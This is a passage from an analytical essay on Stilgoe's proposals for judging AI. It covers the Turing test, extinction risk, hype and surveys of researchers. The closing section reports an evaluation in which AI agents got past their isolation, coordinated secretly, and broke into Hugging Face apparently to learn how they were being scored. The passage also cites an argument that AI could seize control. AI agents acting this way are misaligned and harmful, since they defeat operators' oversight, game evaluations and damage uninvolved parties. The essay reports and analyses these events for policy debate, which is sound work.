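Stilgoe contrasted such ambitions with what AI companies had tried. OpenAI had funded pilot projects called "Democratic Inputs to AI". Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to help shape the principles behind Anthropic's Claude model, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own. One wanted AI not to spread "Marxist communistic ideology". Anthropic then adjusted Claude, and the changes seemed to reduce the model's biases on standard benchmarks.

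Stilgoe welcomed the attempt, and took the word "constitutional" as an admission that companies building AI are engaged in politics. But he thought they were interested in design, not regulation. They would like society to agree on a set of values they can align their systems with, but "politics is rarely that neat".

The exercise itself supports his distinction. A participant could have written that Anthropic should not build Claude at all, but a project for adjusting Claude could not act on that. The public was helping to answer "What should it be like?", a question that takes the product for granted. Gerdes similarly complains that ethics "by design" frames a problem in technical terms from the start and so invites a technical solution.

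In fairness to Anthropic, a company can give the public a say over its own product but has no authority to regulate the industry. If Anthropic had convened people to write the rules for AI, it would have been setting the agenda for its own regulation, which is what Stilgoe complained the biologists did at Asilomar. A government or parliament needs to convene an assembly with that task and respond to its recommendations.

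Even then, an assembly suits some decisions about AI better than others. Its members can weigh one group's gain against another's loss and say how much risk society should accept. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did something similar when it debated who should carry the burden of a long-term emissions target and proposed policies to meet it. An assembly would be poorly suited to finding out why an AI system has just failed, because that takes specialists who can work fast, and some of the details may be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to act before an assembly could meet, but it could limit their powers beforehand and later review whether they stayed within those limits.

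Speech recognition would have needed both kinds of work. An assembly in the 1970s could have debated whether a machine should need a warrant to listen to a telephone call, but discovering RHINEHART thirty years later would have taken inspectors with access to secret programmes.

Choosing members by lot would not remove the obstacles that keep marginalised people out of consultations, and Gerdes warns that participatory projects can widen inequality as a result. Users who take part in research projects often see it as a burden on top of their ordinary work, and may gain no lasting benefit from it. Paying assembly members would help, but people could still turn down the invitation. An assembly could also hear research into the daily lives of those whom AI harms most, so that members would know something about the people who had not come.

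## Was it right to turn away from imitation, doom and hype?

Stilgoe's editorial argued against the Turing test. In articles and interviews around the same time, he also complained about talk of extinction and about inflated promises. The evidence since then supports him more on imitation and hype than on extinction.

### Imitation

Within two years of the editorial, a language model passed the test that Stilgoe wanted to replace. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two experiments in which interrogators held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine, then judged which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from how often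 they picked the people it competed against. They picked GPT-4o 21 percent of the time and ELIZA 23 percent.

ELIZA's score is good evidence for Stilgoe's view. The 1966 program came within seven points of the 30 percent that Turing had forecast for machines, and did slightly better than GPT-4o, which is far more useful. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for refining the test instead of abandoning it, and describes an enhanced version that was much harder for AI to pass than a simple one. But even a harder imitation test would not show whether a hospital should buy the program.

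In October 2025, speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the Turing test's 75th anniversary called for retiring the test. The computer scientist Wendy Hall says in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM) that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings", who are very easy to fool. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the meeting that society was betting heavily on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, partly because language models arguably pass the test.

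Gonçalves replies that such critics are attacking Weizenbaum's version of the test. On this reading, Turing's paper was a thought experiment about whether a machine could *learn* enough to pass for a person. Turing chose conversation because his critics had dismissed chess as too rule-bound. He also ruled out trickery, and said in a 1951 lecture that steering a machine's education towards a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Weizenbaum left out the learning in his version. He published an article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" in 1962, and four years later called his ELIZA experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". When the Loebner Prize began running public chatbot contests in the 1990s, a program called PC Therapist won the first three.

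If Gonçalves is right, Stilgoe named his alternative after the man who did most to turn Turing's argument into a contest in fooling people. But Turing himself put numbers on his forecast, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a learning machine, but people who ran the game were not misreading Turing badly. GPT-4.5 meets his conditions only in part. It learned language from data, as he had hoped, but its instructions to play a persona look a lot like the coaching he wanted to exclude.

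Gonçalves also denies that the goal of imitation is to blame for AI's social harms. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has warned of a "Turing trap", in which machines that substitute for workers reduce their bargaining power and make them more dependent on whoever controls the technology. Gonçalves points out that knitting frames replicated the work of textile craftsmen in the nineteenth century, and blames an economic model that concentrates the wealth from automation. Gonçalves also distrusts the usual remedy of building machines that "augment" people. A knitting frame arguably augmented its operator, but it also took away several other workers' livelihoods.

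Little of this counts against Stilgoe's main claim. His case depends on the Turing test being a poor guide to whether a technology is worth having, not on the test having put anyone out of work, and Gonçalves gives no reason to think it is a good guide. Asking who keeps the wealth from automation amounts to asking Stilgoe's first two questions. The economic argument does make it less likely that a new test would change much by itself. Companies that automate because it is profitable will continue to do so whatever test academics prefer, unless somebody with power over them acts on the answers to Stilgoe's questions.

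Giving up on imitation could also hold back science. According to Gonçalves, the effort to pass the Turing test showed that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. A panel asking "Do we need it?" in 1950 might not have funded the research that led to that discovery.

In August 2026, *Science* published another alternative, "The next Turing tests", by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues. The paper proposes evaluating AI from three standpoints, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre where one of the seven teaches. "Diversity" is about whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than where it ranks on a single ladder towards human or superhuman intelligence. "Partnership" is about whether working with AI empowers people over the long term or leaves them over-reliant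 and less skilled. "Systemicity" is about whether using AI in a given way benefits society overall, not only the user.

Systemicity largely overlaps with Stilgoe's questions about benefits, costs and future generations. Partnership makes part of his question about being human easier to measure, since an evaluator can check whether doctors who have used a system for a year diagnose worse without it. Diversity has no counterpart among the six questions, but it would help answer "Do we need it?", because a buyer must know what a system is good at before comparing it with the alternatives. The three standpoints include nothing as direct as Stilgoe's questions about reversibility and limits, which could lead a panel to withdraw or refuse a system.

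The two proposals may well have arisen independently. CHIA's summary mentions neither Stilgoe nor Weizenbaum. The article shares its name with an October 2025 conference at King's College, Cambridge, where Gonçalves presented his defence of Turing. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, describes a common view at the conference that it was time to move beyond "persuasive imitation".

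### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

In January 2024, Stilgoe called AI developers' talk of existential risks "either irrelevant or deliberate misdirection". TheVIP source was *AI won’t free us from the drudgery of work without regulation*, a paid advertising feature in The Irish Times for a lecture he was about to give in Dublin. He thought these risks got attention because they were exciting, and that they suited politicians because they were apolitical and offered a way to avoid "the messy business of inequity". Later that year, he wrote in a second *Science* editorial that the subject "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes that phrase as typical of a wider complaint.

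Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says he sympathizes mostly with research on existential risk, points out that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Alarm about extinction could make people take all of AI's dangers more seriously, so harms such as bias might get more attention than before. According to a study he cites, attention and resources for present-day harms rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after the open letters that spring. He doesn't claim that the letters caused the rise, because other things were happening in AI that year.

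Experiments have since given stronger evidence. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday warnings made people less concerned about present dangers, and found that they did not. Participants were consistently more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. The sample was 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

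Even some campaigners doubt that extinction holds the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A message that moves people so little seems unlikely to distract them from those subjects.

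However, Stilgoe's complaint was largely about politicians, whose time is closer to fixed than the public's capacity for worry. Surveys of the public can't settle his claim, but someone could test it by comparing how much time and money governments gave to each kind of risk before and after the 2023 warnings.

Calling the warnings "misdirection" is a claim about motive, but a company can have selfish reasons for saying something true. To show that they are "irrelevant", a critic would have to argue that the danger is unreal or too remote to matter. That would mean rebutting Häggström's argument that it is possible, perhaps fairly soon, to build machines far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that these machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless their makers take great care. Häggström complains that critics rarely explain which step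 is wrong, and Stilgoe didn't explain it in the Irish Times feature either.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, draw a conclusion from the warnings that is closer to the Weizenbaum test. They argue that if companies say the technology they are building could be an existential danger, members of the public should not settle for promises of growth, because they help pay for the technology.

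### What AI researchers worry about

Stilgoe has also surveyed AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports a survey from June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers in an online archive, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, giving some answers two or three labels.

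| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology". They offer the 3 percent figure as a corrective to AI safety, a field they think concentrates on long-term, speculative risks. Other results are consistent with their conclusion. Given a list of possible harms, researchers chose the same top three as the British public had in an earlier survey: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts.

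But the open question can't show that researchers dismiss existential risk. It allowed each person one worry, and their greatest worry need not be their only serious one. Respondents named existential risk thirty-odd times as often as lack of public participation, the problem Stilgoe has done most to publicise, but that doesn't mean participation hardly matters. The ranking also depends on how answers are categorised. Besides existential risk and alignment, the survey separately lists advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together the five come to 12 percent, more than malicious use. That total counts some answers twice and includes some that had nothing to do with catastrophe, but O'Donovan and colleagues similarly grouped four kinds of misuse and overuse into a single figure of nearly 25 percent.

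Researchers sound much more worried when asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The mean was 9 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more.

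The two sets of results are compatible, just as a homeowner can worry more about the heating bill than about fire and still buy fire insurance. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

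Each side has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey was designed as if researchers had privileged knowledge of the future. They say that asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they disagree, and they note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the organisation. The complaint about disagreement is only partly fair, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers, and 64 percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

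In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace responded in October 2025 to criticisms of her survey and criticised O'Donovan's, whose first results were already out. She put the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers, and pointed out that O'Donovan's team had excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent of those invited finished it, and the analysed responses come to 4.3 percent. Grace paid her respondents and left risk out of the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already alarmed. The median stayed at 5 percent among those of her respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

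The 5 percent is still not a reliable forecast, and Grace doesn't say it is. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 but every *job* only by 2116, though the two are nearly the same thing. Grace also concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. She argues that every policy on AI rests on a guess about the future anyway, and that the survey disproves the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried. The survey supports that last, modest claim. O'Donovan's survey supports a different one, that most researchers would not bring up extinction first.

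Stilgoe is more moderate about hype than his reputation might suggest. In the Irish Times feature he said that a lot of the excitement about AI was justified. He objected to the idea that benefits such as freedom from drudgery would "happen naturally", because somebody has to work out what they would take and "who needs to do what". This objection holds up well as AI improves, since a system can do everything its maker promised and still leave all the gains with its owner. Some people in the industry are also concerned about hype. In O'Donovan's survey, 7 percent of researchers at companies named it as their greatest worry, compared with 4 percent elsewhere.

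People who are suspicious of hype can also go wrong, if they plan for weaker technology than they get. Grace's survey respondents estimated when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the estimate in 2023 was 13 years earlier than in 2022. Stilgoe warned that governments might end up regulating "an imaginary technology", but they might also regulate one that is already out of date.

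### Can the test leave catastrophe out?

Both surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

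A break-in at one company is very far from extinction, but it does show large numbers of AI systems getting past limits that their operators thought they had set. That problem falls under alignment and control, which only 4 percent of researchers ranked first in 2024. The break-in was also a present harm, with an identifiable victim that had nothing to do with the evaluation. Stilgoe's distinction between science fiction and "what's actually happening", in the Irish Times feature's wording, is hard to apply to this case.

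Public opinion is another difficulty for Stilgoe. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. "Somewhat concerned" may mean only mild worry, and people who report concern may still care more about their jobs, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did. But O'Donovan and colleagues advise policymakers to stop "speculating on future potential risks" and work on those "already of clear public concern". In the United States, the threat to human survival is now both a potential future risk and a clear public concern. If experts removed it from a public panel's agenda because they thought it fanciful, they would be doing what Stilgoe criticised the biologists at Asilomar for doing.

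Many of the harms people expect also fall between a biased hiring tool and the end of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave 70 percent.

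Stilgoe's six questions cover these risks, so his list is broader than his comments about doom. The questions about reversibility and future generations apply to extinction, which is irreversible and would leave no future generations. The question about international security covers attacks by AI agents. The first two questions apply too, because everyone would suffer in a catastrophe, while the profits from running the risk go to a few companies and their investors. This makes existential risk political, contrary to Stilgoe's view.

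To use the list this way, though, a panel would need two things that Stilgoe doesn't provide: an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and an earlier point at which to ask the questions. Without the estimate, it cannot weigh a small but certain benefit against a possible disaster. It would have to ask for the kind of rough probability that he and his co-authors criticised Grace for collecting, and treat it with the caution she recommends. A hospital can ask the six questions when it is deciding whether to buy a product, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an evaluation. Somebody needed to ask beforehand whether OpenAI could stop them if they got out, and who else would be harmed if it couldn't.
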